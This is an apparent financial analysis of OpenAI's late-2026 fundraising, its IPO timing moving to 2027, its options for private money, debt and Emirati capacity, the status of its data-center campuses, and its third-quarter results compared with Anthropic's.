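| Wealthy individuals | About $3 billion, if March is a guide | After the large investors | 0.2% of the company, plus any bank fees | The individuals |
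| Bank credit lines | About $5 billion | Now, if still unused | Interest and fees | The banks |
| Bonds and loans secured on chips | Perhaps tens of billions | Probably 2027 or later | Interest, perhaps 9% a year | Lenders, and shareholders, who rank behind them |
| Emirati funds | Up to $10 billion discussed | Partly paid in November | Shares, plus rent if OpenAI leases capacity | The funds and their own investors |

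These amounts overlap, because the individuals and the Emirati funds are buying into the autumn round.

### How the listing moved from 2026 to 2027

To list in the United States, a company files a registration statement called an S-1 with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator. It can submit drafts confidentially for SEC staff to review. It must publish the document at least 15 days before its roadshow, the investor meetings at which its bankers collect orders. The company and its banks then set a price and sell the shares, and public trading begins.

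OpenAI said on 8 June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted an S-1 but had not decided when to list (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). Its executives had disagreed about the date for months. According to *OpenAI: Waiting for $1 Trillion* (Rolfes, 2026), an analyst's note from the financial data company PitchBook, chief financial officer Sarah Friar had favored 2027 since October 2025, while Sam Altman was preparing for September 2026.

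According to Rolfes, stock market conditions settled the argument. Elon Musk's rocket and AI company SpaceX listed in June in the largest IPO ever. Its shares soon fell 35% from their peak, though they stayed above the offer price. Advisers then told OpenAI's management that it could list in 2026 at a valuation below $1 trillion or wait until 2027 and try for $1 trillion. Altman reportedly refused to accept less than $1 trillion. SoftBank's shares fell as much as 13% in Tokyo on the news.

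Friar told staff in August that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", or sooner if its growth held up. She described the IPO as "another fundraise" and said the $122 billion raised in March gave the company flexibility (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*, citing CNBC). In September Altman said it was an "ill-advised moment to go public", though he did not blame the markets (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*).

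On 4 November, two days before the first close of the autumn round, Greg Brockman said that OpenAI expected to be ready for an IPO in 2027. Being ready for an IPO is a weaker promise than the one Friar made. Brockman also said that business customers now provided most of OpenAI's revenue (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). Their share had been just over 40% in March.

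The narrower target of the first half of 2027 comes from the Financial Times report of 1 December. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) repeats it, but none of the three executives named that window in the statements above. To list by the end of June, OpenAI would need to publish its S-1 by about the end of May, judging by Anthropic, which published its own on 26 October and listed in November.

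### How much a listing could raise

In October 2025 Reuters reported that OpenAI might raise at least $60 billion in a share listing, at a valuation of up to $1 trillion (SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reportedly planning 2026-2027 IPO at valuation of up to $1T* (2025)). That figure is more than a year old and comes from an early stage of the talks. To estimate the supply of shares from the largest expected listings, Rolfes assumes that each company sells a high single-digit percentage of itself. If OpenAI sold 8% at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, the stake would be worth $100 billion.

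An IPO that raised $60 billion would last OpenAI about 13 months at the average burn rate it projects to 2030, and would cover 43% of the $140 billion it has to find. Even a $100 billion IPO would cover only 71%, leaving another $40 billion to raise. But the listing would make later share sales easier, because a listed company can sell further shares much faster than a private one, as Oracle showed in November.

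The reported size of an IPO can exceed what the company receives, because employees or early investors may sell their own shares in the offering and keep that money. Fees are minor by comparison. BNN Bloomberg's *BofA extends first US$520 million loan to OpenAI ahead of IPO* (2026), a Reuters story, puts the fees on very large IPOs in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

### What an S-1 would show about contracts and losses

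Most of the uncertainty about OpenAI's compute commitments comes from its not publishing accounts, and an S-1 would remove much of it. OpenAI would have to include audited financial statements, discuss the cash it needs to meet its known obligations, describe the risks to the business, and attach its most important contracts. Rolfes writes that a prospectus requires a precision about obligations, take-or-pay terms and depreciation that private investors never demanded.

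The document should show whether the Oracle contract is worth about $300 billion and what OpenAI owes if it leaves early. It should also give the period of the $250 billion Microsoft commitment and any yearly minimum. OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion for computing in 2025, according to leaked figures that Rolfes cites. At that rate it would need more than 14 years to spend $250 billion, so either its payments must rise steeply or the contract runs for a long time. The document should also show whether Nvidia paid cash for its March shares.

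OpenAI could still keep some details secret. The SEC lets companies black out contract terms that are commercially sensitive and not material to investors, and a supplier would probably ask OpenAI to hide the price per megawatt. Companies also tend to leave forecasts out of an S-1, partly because US law gives forecasts in an IPO less protection against lawsuits. So the $856 billion compute forecast and the $278 billion burn projection may never appear in OpenAI's S-1.

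The losses would look bad in absolute terms. Rolfes put OpenAI's 2025 operating loss at about $21 billion on revenue of $13.1 billion. He thought waiting would help, because a 2027 prospectus would feature 2026 results from a company closer to breaking even before training costs. OpenAI's results since July mostly don't support that view. Its adjusted operating losses for the second and third quarters of 2026 alone total $21 billion, and its cash burn for the year, which he expected to be about $27 billion, is now $45 billion. But the loss per dollar of revenue, including pay in shares, fell from $1.60 in 2025 to $1.35 in the third quarter of 2026.

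Disclosure could raise or lower the price, depending on what investors currently assume. Some distrust OpenAI's annualized revenue and its spending commitments. Audited revenue and cancelable contracts would reassure them, while strict minimum payments would confirm their fears. OpenAI knows which is true, and some of its private investors may have seen more than the public. A cautious buyer has a good reason to wait for the S-1 before investing at a $1.25 trillion valuation.

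### The private valuation and the listing price

OpenAI can list below the $1.25 trillion valuation if its board and any investors with a veto agree. But the valuation has raised the price at which a listing looks like a success. When Altman insisted on $1 trillion in June, that was 17% above the last private valuation, $852 billion. A listing at $1 trillion today would be 20% below the $1.25 trillion valuation.

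The November investors would then hold shares worth less than they paid. Late investors in private companies sometimes negotiate a ratchet, which gives them extra shares if the IPO price is too low. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI granted one. If it did, and listed at $1 trillion, it would have to issue about $2.3 billion of extra shares to restore the full value of the $11 billion stake. The other owners would bear that cost, but it would be only 0.2% of the company. The damage to OpenAI's reputation among investors would probably matter more.

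If its revenue grows, OpenAI can reach a higher price without persuading investors to pay a higher multiple. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of September. The table shows what the company would be worth at the end of March 2027 under three growth rates and three multiples of revenue. The multiples are 15, which Rolfes uses for a mature technology platform; 20.5, which was Anthropic's in July; and 25, which is OpenAI's in the autumn round.

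| Growth in each of two quarters | Annualized revenue in March 2027 | At 15 times | At 20.5 times | At 25 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $61 billion | $0.91 trillion | $1.24 trillion | $1.51 trillion |
| 18% | $70 billion | $1.04 trillion | $1.43 trillion | $1.74 trillion |
| 30% | $85 billion | $1.27 trillion | $1.73 trillion | $2.11 trillion |

If OpenAI grows at the 30% its 2027 plan requires, it can justify a $1.25 trillion valuation even at the lowest multiple. The top right of the table is unlikely because investors pay high multiples for fast growth and would pay lower ones if growth fell to 10%.

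In September, investors offered a valuation of $1.2 trillion, apparently believing that OpenAI's annualized revenue was near $70 billion. This suggests they would accept a multiple of about 17 times revenue. At that multiple, OpenAI needs about $73 billion in annualized revenue to support a $1.25 trillion valuation, which requires growth of 21% in each of the two quarters. That is slightly faster than its growth in the second quarter but less than half its rate in the third. Whether OpenAI can list at that valuation is therefore a fairly close call, and two more quarters of results could settle it.

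### More private money

OpenAI could keep selling shares to private funds, starting with the $9 billion left in the autumn round. Axios' *OpenAI opens the door to individual investors* (2026) reported in March that $35 billion of Amazon's investment still depended on conditions, such as an IPO before the end of 2028. Amazon has since paid its full $50 billion, PYMNTS reported. Axios also reported that Nvidia and SoftBank were each due to pay $10 billion on 1 July and another $10 billion on 1 October. The fixed dates make it more likely that Nvidia promised cash rather than chips. If Nvidia and SoftBank also paid on time, OpenAI can expect no more large payments from the March round.

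SoftBank has been OpenAI's most willing investor, but it is investing borrowed money. In September it arranged a two-year loan of $11.87 billion from about 20 banks for its OpenAI investments, according to Business Standard's *Softbank Group gets upsized $11.9 billion loan in OpenAI funding push* (2026). An earlier attempt to borrow $10 billion with its OpenAI shares as security had stalled. SoftBank reopened those talks in July by adding a corporate guarantee, which makes SoftBank itself responsible for repayment (Stanciuc (2026), in *SoftBank revives $10bn OpenAI-backed loan with a new sweetener for lenders*). The banks evidently did not think a claim on unlisted OpenAI shares was enough security.

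A listing would give those shares a daily price and make them better collateral for loans. SoftBank therefore has a strong interest in an early IPO, particularly because its two-year loan falls due around September 2028, close to when OpenAI's present cash would run out. Until OpenAI lists, further money from SoftBank depends on how much more its lenders will lend.

In OpenAI's planned tender offer, which Rolfes discusses, investors would buy existing shares from employees, so the company would receive no money. The sale may also compete with the funding round for the same buyers.

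### Wealthy individuals

OpenAI first sold shares to individuals through banks in the March round. These individuals paid over $3 billion, according to OpenAI (2026), about a quarter of what the round raised from investors other than Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank. The sale was a private placement, meaning the banks offered the shares to selected clients instead of the public. US rules generally limit such sales to people above certain income or wealth thresholds, on the theory that they can afford to lose the money.

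OpenAI planned to repeat the sale in the autumn round. Another $3 billion would cover about three weeks of the company's average projected cash burn. The sale may raise less than that, since one adviser found no interest among wealthy clients.

The clients' reluctance makes sense. In March they bought in at a valuation of $852 billion, with an IPO expected within months. The autumn price is almost 50% higher, and individuals have the same reason as other investors to wait for the listing. A large fund may accept those terms in return for a bigger allocation or a commercial relationship with OpenAI, neither of which an individual client gets.

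In March OpenAI also announced that several exchange-traded funds run by ARK Invest, an American investment firm, would hold its shares. Anyone can buy shares in these funds on a stock exchange, but most of those purchases send no money to OpenAI. The company raises money only if ARK uses new cash to buy newly issued OpenAI shares.

### OpenAI's own borrowing

OpenAI has borrowed little in its own name for a company with such large commitments. In March it expanded its revolving credit facility to about $4.7 billion and had drawn none of it. A revolving facility lets the company borrow up to the limit, repay and borrow again. The company usually pays a small fee on the unused part.

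At least eleven banks share the facility, so their average commitment is at most about $430 million. Bank of America added a $520 million credit line in July, which made it one of OpenAI's largest lenders, according to BNN Bloomberg. The facility and the credit line total about $5.2 billion, or five weeks of average cash burn. The credit is useful if a payment arrives late, but it can't finance a data center program.

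The corporate bond market could supply much more. *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs* (Rao, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that bankers for both companies were pressing them in September to get investment-grade ratings quickly. Such a rating would open the bond market to OpenAI and end Nvidia's obligation at the Ohio campus. But rating agencies look for cash to pay interest, and OpenAI expects to burn $40 billion in 2027. A rating will be easier to get after an IPO has raised tens of billions of dollars.

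A company can borrow against chips without being profitable. Anthropic arranged $35 billion of chip-backed bonds in June, which Rolfes takes as proof that private lenders will deal with leading AI companies. OpenAI would find such a deal hard to copy because it rents most of its chips and cannot pledge equipment that belongs to Oracle or Microsoft. The chips it is designing with Broadcom would be better collateral, if OpenAI ends up owning them.

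Suppose OpenAI borrowed $20 billion for five years at 9%, a little more than Oracle's most expensive November bonds. It would pay $1.8 billion a year in interest and then repay the $20 billion, for a total of $29 billion. If it instead sold $20 billion of shares at a $1.25 trillion valuation, it would give up 1.6% of the company. That stake would be worth more than $29 billion if OpenAI were worth more than about $1.8 trillion after five years. An optimistic owner should therefore prefer debt. But OpenAI would have to pay interest even in a year when revenue fell short of expectations, and while it is losing money it could do so only from its reserves or by raising more.

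### Emirati investors and the capacity option

Investment funds from the United Arab Emirates can offer OpenAI money and a place to put computers. MGX closed a fund of nearly $50 billion in June, with money from regional sovereign wealth funds, foreign pension funds and other institutions, according to *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (Dina, 2026). MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the country's national security adviser. Its founding partners are Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state investor with $385 billion, and the AI company G42.

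The $10 billion that MGX's syndicate discussed would be a fifth of that fund if MGX supplied it alone. A fund that also invests in chips, data centers and OpenAI's competitors is unlikely to invest that much repeatedly. Mubadala has far more money, so the amount of Emirati investment probably depends more on political and commercial interest in OpenAI than on wealth.

While it was raising the money, OpenAI was also negotiating a separate commercial agreement for more computing capacity from the UAE, according to 金融界's *OpenAI接近完成新一轮融资，估值约1.25万亿美元* (2026), a Chinese summary of CNBC's October report. The Financial Times later described an option to lease new capacity in the region. Typically, such an option requires the owner to provide the capacity on agreed terms if OpenAI requests it before a deadline, and lets OpenAI decline without owing anything beyond any fee it paid for the option.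 If the parties haven't agreed on a price, the option is worth much less, because the owner could set one too high to be attractive.

The option brings in no cash. If OpenAI leased 1 gigawatt at the five-year rates that Cape Fear Advisors found, it would pay $9.7 billion to $18.7 billion a year. An Emirati investment of $10 billion would cover about the first six to twelve months of that rent.

It is unclear whether OpenAI has signed the option. Altman was in Abu Dhabi on 2 November for the signing of four agreements. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes them as covering government, investment and energy, along with a five-year deal to distribute OpenAI's models. A capacity lease would probably be a separate document. OpenAI already runs some of its models on chips in the UAE, so the arrangement would extend an existing presence.

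New capacity would also depend on US export policy. Since 2023 the United States has required licenses to export the most advanced AI chips to the UAE. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. At about 2 kilowatts per chip, including the rest of the rack, those would draw around 70 megawatts. A 1-gigawatt site would need roughly fourteen times as many. OpenAI's new capacity might need new licenses, depending on the chips, who owns them and the rules when they ship. If the US government refused a license, the owner could not deliver the capacity. OpenAI would normally owe no rent, but it would lose capacity it may have been counting on.

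### Is the round only a bridge to the IPO?

OpenAI called the autumn round a bridge, which is financing meant to last until a larger and more permanent sum arrives. On this view, the small total hardly matters because public investors will soon provide far more. This is right only if OpenAI has enough cash to reach the listing, investors are willing to buy a huge new issue, and the price is acceptable to OpenAI and its recent investors.

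On its current forecasts, OpenAI should enter 2027 with $91 billion to $97 billion in cash and still have more than $70 billion at the end of June. Rolfes's figures are much worse, with operating cash burn of $63 billion in 2027 and a total outflow, including investment, of about $110 billion in 2028. On those numbers, OpenAI would start 2028 with $28 billion to $34 billion and run out around April. The listing could therefore slip several months past the first half of 2027 without causing a cash emergency. The $11 billion bridge from November is also barely needed. It extends OpenAI's cash by about three months at the 2027 rate, and the company could have reached a June listing without it.

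Anthropic raised over $100 billion in November, weeks after a sharp fall in AI shares, which suggests the market can absorb an offering this big. By comparison, all US IPOs in 2025 together raised roughly $45 billion, by Rolfes's count. But SpaceX's slide in June helped push OpenAI's IPO into 2027. OpenAI would also be seeking money from many funds that have just bought Anthropic shares. And if Anthropic's insiders are subject to the customary six-month ban on selling, they will be free to sell from around May, in the middle of OpenAI's planned window.

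The price is the most doubtful part. Rolfes argued in July that OpenAI's decision to wait showed that management thought investors would value the company at less than $1 trillion. Four months later investors put in $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, so either he was wrong about demand or the rise in revenue changed it. But $11 billion is a small sale, and OpenAI could not find buyers for even $20 billion at that price. An IPO would have to raise at least three times as much. Rolfes also thought a 2027 listing would benefit if business revenue caught up with consumer revenue and if advertising and shopping brought in substantial income. Brockman says business revenue has already caught up, but investors still bought less than OpenAI wanted to sell.

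OpenAI does not strictly need a price above the last round, though. Raising $60 billion at $1 trillion would give new investors 5.7% of the company, compared with 4.6% at $1.25 trillion, and that extra dilution is tolerable for a year of funding. The danger is that Altman insists on $1.25 trillion, as he insisted on $1 trillion in June, and postpones the listing again. OpenAI could withstand one such delay, into late 2027 or early 2028, but it would then be negotiating with a smaller reserve and with suppliers and lenders who had seen it miss two dates.

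## Which computing plans could be delayed, and what OpenAI has done since the cut

OpenAI's $10 billion cut to its funding target is unlikely to delay the data centers it expects to start using in 2027, because its suppliers are already building them and paying for most of the work. The cut could delay plans for 2028 and later, especially a campus in Georgia that OpenAI intends to build itself. Most of OpenAI's public actions since the cut have addressed a different problem, whether towns and state governments will let it build.

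### Does a smaller round force a smaller build-out?

The argument that it does needs four premises:

1. OpenAI has less money than a full round would have given it.
2. It would have spent the missing money on computing capacity.
3. It cannot replace that money before the bills arrive.
4. Money sets the pace of construction, and power, chips and permission to build do not.

The cut leaves OpenAI with $10 billion less if it fills the reduced round and $19 billion less if nobody else invests. It would probably have spent most of that money on compute eventually, since compute is its main cost. But OpenAI should finish 2026 with more than $90 billion, so the extra cash would have stayed in the bank until about 2028. That gives OpenAI time to replace it, most likely through the 2027 share listing.

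Funding does not determine how quickly several of the sites below can proceed. If a developer is waiting for a permit to run gas engines, another $10 billion for OpenAI will not make the permit arrive sooner.

A weak funding round could more plausibly delay computing projects through OpenAI's suppliers, because their lenders may become more cautious. This would affect projects that still need loans much more than those whose builders already have the money, as Oracle says it does for its OpenAI contract.

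### The sites in late 2026

OpenAI's most advanced site is Abilene, where Oracle owns the chips. On 10 September, Oracle's Clay Magouyrk told analysts that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 megawatts of power for computers. The research group Epoch AI, which tracks the campus with satellite images and filings, estimates in *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) that the last two buildings probably opened around 1 November, bringing the total to 824 megawatts. The date is based on how long an earlier building took. Oracle still called the campus "nearly complete" on 20 November, so some work may have remained.

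The next Texas campus, in Shackelford County, is 20 kilometers away. The developer Vantage is putting up ten buildings there, each with about 140 megawatts for Oracle's chips. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* (2026), last updated in July, projects that the first building will be fully running in August 2027 and the tenth in November 2028.

Oracle appears to be ahead of that estimate, since it said in November that it would hand over the first racks of chips within weeks. At Abilene, the first racks arrived in June 2025, and Epoch AI thinks the first building was fully running by late September. At the same speed, Shackelford's first building could be working in the spring of 2027. However, a state filing lists February 2027 as that building's completion date, so Oracle may be installing the first racks before construction is finished.

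Shackelford's power supply was in doubt until 19 November, when the power company VoltaGrid received permission to run 620 gas engines there, with a capacity of 2,582 megawatts. The permit followed a two-month pause in Texas permits for data centers' gas plants. Thomas (2026) writes in *Texas Clears the Way* that VoltaGrid's earlier permit, for 709 megawatts, covered less than half of what the campus needs. At the new permit's ratio of engines to computers, 709 megawatts would have supported fewer than three of the ten buildings. A much longer pause could therefore have begun to delay the campus around the end of 2027, however much money OpenAI had raised.

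| Site | Who is building it | Planned size | Expected opening | Status or main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Oracle and partners | 824 megawatts | 2025 to late 2026 | Nearly complete |
| Undisclosed US sites | TensorWave | 457 megawatts | First half of 2027 to early 2028 | Contract announced 16 November |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage, for Oracle | 1,400 megawatts | 2027 to late 2028 | Under construction, with its gas permit |
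| Wisconsin | Vantage, for Oracle | – | Second half of 2027 | No approval yet in October for its grid connection |
| New Mexico | Oracle and partners | – | To late 2028 | Under construction |
| Pike County, Ohio | SB Energy | 8,000 megawatts | 2028 to 2032 | Needs new power plants after the first 800 megawatts |
| Effingham County, Georgia | OpenAI | 3,200 megawatts of grid power | 2028 to 2032 | Still needs permits and financing |

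The New Mexico site could be the biggest of the Oracle campuses that Epoch AI describes. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* (2026) projects that the site will have about five times Abilene's computing power by the end of 2028.

A campus that Vantage is building for Oracle in Wisconsin may miss its planned start in the second half of 2027. By early October, the state regulator had not approved the power lines the campus needs, according to ServerNews' *Крупный ИИ ЦОД Oracle в Висконсине не хотят подключать к электросети* (2026), a Russian summary of reporting by The Register. Researchers at the data firm Aterio gave this warning about electricity before OpenAI cut its round.

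Most of the planned capacity is still to come. In April, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) projected that seven American sites would exceed 9 gigawatts by 2029. Abilene at full size is about 9% of that.

### Which plans OpenAI can slow cheaply

The cost of delaying a plan depends mainly on what OpenAI or its supplier has already signed and spent. The table ranks the plans from easiest to hardest to delay.

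| Kind of plan | Example | Cash OpenAI keeps by waiting | What waiting costs OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexercised option | Cerebras capacity beyond 750 megawatts; Emirati capacity, if the option is signed | All the future rent | The reserved capacity, once the option expires |
| Chips not yet ordered | Most of the 6-gigawatt AMD plan | The purchase price or rent | Its place in the production queue, and some AMD warrants |
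| Campus OpenAI would own | Effingham County | Most of the construction cost | Little at first, then more as it signs power and building contracts |
| Later stages of a leased campus | Pike County after the first 800 megawatts | Rent from about 2029 | Depends on the lease |
| Site a supplier is building | Shackelford County | Possibly nothing | Compensation or minimum payments, unless the supplier agrees to wait |
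| Capacity already running | Abilene | Almost nothing | The computing power that serves customers now |

OpenAI can let an option lapse without explaining why. It can also order AMD's chips more slowly, though it would then wait longer for its AMD warrants. More than 5 gigawatts of the AMD plan remains after the TensorWave contract. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI could delay its Broadcom chips, because the number it has firmly ordered is not public.

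A shortage of cash could do the most damage in Georgia. Local officials expect OpenAI to spend $20 billion on a 1,400-acre campus, according to Bryan County News' *OpenAI plans $20B data center in Effingham County* (2026). The headline of Collins (2026), *OpenAI is spending $30 billion*, gives a higher figure. Neither sum would cover a full set of chips, because at Abilene's estimated cost of $38 million per megawatt, chips included, 3,200 megawatts would cost about $120 billion.

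The $10 billion cut equals a third to a half of the reported cost of the Georgia campus. Developers have to raise the cost of construction for buildings that OpenAI rents, but for this campus OpenAI has to raise it or find a partner who will. It could sell the site to a developer and rent it back, which would save cash now and add to its bills in the 2030s.

At Shackelford, by contrast, Oracle and Vantage have already committed to much of the spending, so asking them to stop would save OpenAI little before the rent starts, and Oracle would want compensation. OpenAI would benefit only if Oracle welcomed the delay, for instance because another customer wanted the chips.

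### What OpenAI has done since 30 October

On 4 November, the day after the midterm elections, OpenAI executives discussed whether to revise the computing capacity they expect in 2027, The Wall Street Journal reported, citing one person familiar with the discussions. According to Radar Digital's summary of the story, *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026), the executives were worried about victories by candidates who want to restrict data centers, and they had announced no cuts, postponements or cancellations.

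Shackelford may explain why an election in November 2026 would threaten capacity for 2027, since the campuses in Georgia and Ohio will not open before 2028. When the executives met, Texas had not yet approved the larger gas plant, and the governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, had promised to pause all data center permits. She has since said that she cannot stop sites that already have permits. If Shackelford was the concern, that concern had largely gone by 19 November.

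On 5 November OpenAI published the National Community Compact, its promises to the communities where it builds. It will pay the full cost of electricity and related infrastructure for future American campuses that it owns and operates, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses* (2026). It will also negotiate a local agreement for each campus while residents can still change the plans, and publish each site's water and electricity use.

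OpenAI also promised not to bind public officials with nondisclosure agreements, but made exceptions for security, trade secrets and "competitively sensitive information". The last exception could cover much of what residents want to know, such as the size of a planned site before OpenAI has bought the land.

Some of this dates from January, when OpenAI first promised to pay for its electricity and grid upgrades, as Deutscher (2026) notes in *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*. OpenAI told Fortune that the compact had been months in the making, so it was probably not a hurried response to the vote.

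OpenAI's promise with the clearest financial effect is to provide financial assurances, before major spending begins, that protect other electricity customers if it delays, shrinks or cancels a campus. These are usually cash deposits or bank guarantees. If a utility spent $2 billion on power lines for a campus that OpenAI then abandoned, an assurance covering the full amount would make OpenAI pay for them. Otherwise, the utility might recover the money from households.

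This promise makes OpenAI's own campuses more acceptable to their neighbors and more expensive to abandon. It also ties up cash or bank credit early in a project, and OpenAI's known credit lines total only about $5.2 billion. A company planning to cut its own construction would be unwise to make such a promise. But the promise covers only campuses that OpenAI owns and operates, which excludes Abilene, Shackelford and the leased campus in Ohio. OpenAI has made separate commitments in Ohio.

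On 6 November, the day of the round's first close, Sarah Friar told CNBC that OpenAI had to "keep investing to meet customer demand" and would build relationships with communities "so we can get the compute we need". She also disputed suggestions that OpenAI had reduced its fundraising ambitions, according to Reuters' *OpenAI to press ahead with data-center expansion despite midterm sweep* (2026).

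Her denial is hard to reconcile with a target that had fallen by a third, unless she meant everything OpenAI plans to raise and not only this round. She was also still looking for investors, so she was unlikely to announce a retreat. The six-year contract that OpenAI and TensorWave announced ten days later is better evidence that OpenAI meant to keep expanding. The companies had presumably been negotiating for weeks or months, so the contract shows at least that OpenAI did not back out when the round shrank.

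OpenAI's contract with TensorWave is signed, but the capacity could still be delayed if investors' doubts about OpenAI make it harder for TensorWave to borrow. TensorWave raised $350 million from investors in June and says it has secured more than 2 gigawatts of long-term data center capacity, Dina reports. At Abilene's cost per megawatt, OpenAI's 457 megawatts would cost about $17 billion, roughly fifty times what TensorWave raised. TensorWave will need less than that if it rents its buildings, and AMD's chips may be cheaper than Nvidia's, but it will still have to borrow billions on the strength of OpenAI's promise to pay.

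### Power, chips and local opposition

Electricity is the best-documented limit on OpenAI's sites. It nearly delayed the later buildings at Shackelford and may delay Wisconsin. In Ohio, OpenAI expects the first 800 megawatts in 2028, mostly through existing power lines, but the other 7,200 depend on new generation, including natural gas plants. In Georgia, OpenAI has agreed to let the utility cut its supply by up to 1,000 megawatts, almost a third of the campus's contracted power, when demand is high. OpenAI wants regulators to give faster grid connections to campuses that can reduce their use in this way.

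Less is known about chip deliveries. Epoch AI expects Shackelford to use Nvidia's Rubin chips, which are newer than the ones at Abilene, so a production problem at Nvidia could leave finished buildings partly empty. Epoch AI allows six months between the end of construction and full operation, partly to install equipment. Oracle's promise to hand over racks within weeks suggests that chips are not delaying the first building.

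Voters have become a serious obstacle to new sites. On 3 November, they favored limiting data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026).

| Result on 3 November | Measures |
|---|---|
| Approved full bans | 5 |
| Approved partial bans, such as bans on large sites | 12 |
| Approved six-month moratoriums | 3 |
| Approved zoning rules, public votes or financial guarantees | 5 |
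| Rejected proposals to allow or advance projects | 6 |
| Went against data centers in non-binding votes | 9 |
| Rejected a review requirement for developments | 1 |

By 13 November, the count for the year was 46 of 47 data center measures, and four more measures were due in December (McCauley (2026), *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*).

*The midterms didn't stop the AI buildout. They simply repriced it* (Gioino, 2026) argues that voters set conditions on data centers instead of rejecting them. Voters in Perry, Ohio, for example, required large developers seeking tax breaks to post financial guarantees, and OpenAI offered to do much the same two days later. Gioino's argument fits the vote as a whole, but it fits a company of OpenAI's size less well. Several Ohio towns banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, and one building at Abilene uses about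 103 megawatts. Gioino acknowledges that a gigawatt campus cannot meet such a limit, however much its developer pays.

The votes did not directly affect OpenAI's main campuses. None of the 41 measures was in Texas, Georgia or New Mexico, and the one in Wisconsin concerned a different site, in Janesville. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports 21 measures in Ohio, but none of the towns that Trapnell or Gioino names is in Pike County.

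OpenAI faces more danger from state governments. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data center construction. A statewide ban could apply to the later stages of the Pike County campus, which need new power plants and presumably more permits. Candidates who favor moratoriums or stricter conditions also won in Georgia, where OpenAI's plans are at an earlier stage. Shackelford is safer because construction is well under way and VoltaGrid has its permit.

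Opposition can also reduce the money available for construction. Reuters reported that US shares lost about $2.5 trillion in value on 5 November, the day before OpenAI's first close, because investors feared slower construction. In Clarksville, Arkansas, residents forced a December vote on up to $55 billion of bonds for another company's data center. A vote against the bonds could make the project much harder to finance, although it would not decide whether the developer may build.

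### What a delay would mean for training and for users

A building delay in 2027 would deprive OpenAI of more computing power than an earlier delay to a building using the same amount of electricity, because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI measures each site's computing power by the number of Nvidia's older H100 chips needed to match it. Abilene will match about 1.02 million H100s when complete. The first three Shackelford buildings should match 925,000 with about half of Abilene's electrical power.

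Suppose OpenAI trains a model for 90 days with all of Abilene. If it could combine Abilene with those three buildings and use both efficiently, it could finish the same training in 47 days or use 1.9 times as much computation in 90 days. If the buildings opened six months late, OpenAI would have to release a smaller model or wait longer for the larger one. Its business depends on that timing, since growth slowed in early 2026 and recovered after a model launch in June, according to Greg Brockman.

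Users would notice a shortage of computing for ChatGPT sooner than a shortage for training, because OpenAI can postpone a training job by a month but has to answer a ChatGPT question within seconds. When demand exceeds capacity, it can limit how often people use its best models, answer more slowly, raise prices or take chips away from training. Taking chips from training protects this quarter's revenue but leaves less computing for developing later models. OpenAI plans to triple its revenue in 2027, which would be hard to do while taking any of these steps.

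Renting capacity to replace a delayed building would be expensive. If one 140-megawatt Shackelford building opened six months late, OpenAI would avoid between $0.7 billion and $1.3 billion of rent at typical five-year rates. Renting the same capacity elsewhere for those six months, at the short-term rate of $40 million a year per megawatt, would cost $2.8 billion, if that much capacity were available. OpenAI has more than $90 billion in the bank, so it has no good reason to delay such a building to save money.

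## How OpenAI's position compares with Anthropic's

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, received about $117.6 billion from selling shares in November 2026, more than ten times what OpenAI collected that month. It also has higher revenue and much smaller losses. OpenAI has a very large consumer business and roughly as much computing capacity on order as Anthropic, and its revenue grew slightly faster in the third quarter.

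### Third-quarter results

Anthropic disclosed its third-quarter results in an IPO filing on 2 November, and OpenAI gave investors its own figures eight days later, Dina reports.

| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Growth from the second quarter | Almost 50% | About 47% |
| Adjusted operating margin | -109% | 15% |
| Adjusted operating result | Loss of $10.9 billion | Profit of about $2.5 billion |
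| Operating result, including pay in shares | Loss of $13.5 billion | Loss of $567 million |

Part of the revenue gap comes from accounting. Anthropic sells some of its models through cloud companies and counts those sales in full, while OpenAI counts only its share of some partner sales. Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a model, and the cloud company keeps $20. The developer ends up with $80 under either method, but it records $100 of revenue and a $20 cost under Anthropic's, and $80 of revenue and no cost under OpenAI's.

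Accounting is unlikely to explain most of the gap. Cloud partners would have to keep 41% of everything Anthropic sells to account for the full $7 billion. If half of Anthropic's sales went through partners and they kept 20%, OpenAI's method would reduce Anthropic's revenue by only $1.7 billion, to about $15.3 billion. (Those two percentages are invented, but the partners' cut would have to be implausibly large to change the ranking.)

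Dollar losses are the same under both methods, so they make a better comparison. OpenAI's operating loss was about 24 times Anthropic's. It was also larger than all of Anthropic's operating losses since its founding, according to a Financial Times passage quoted in The News International's *OpenAI's struggles come to the surface* (2026).

Anthropic's net loss looks far worse, at $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, attributes most of it to convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. The notes became more valuable as Anthropic did, and the company had to record the increase as a loss although it paid out no cash.

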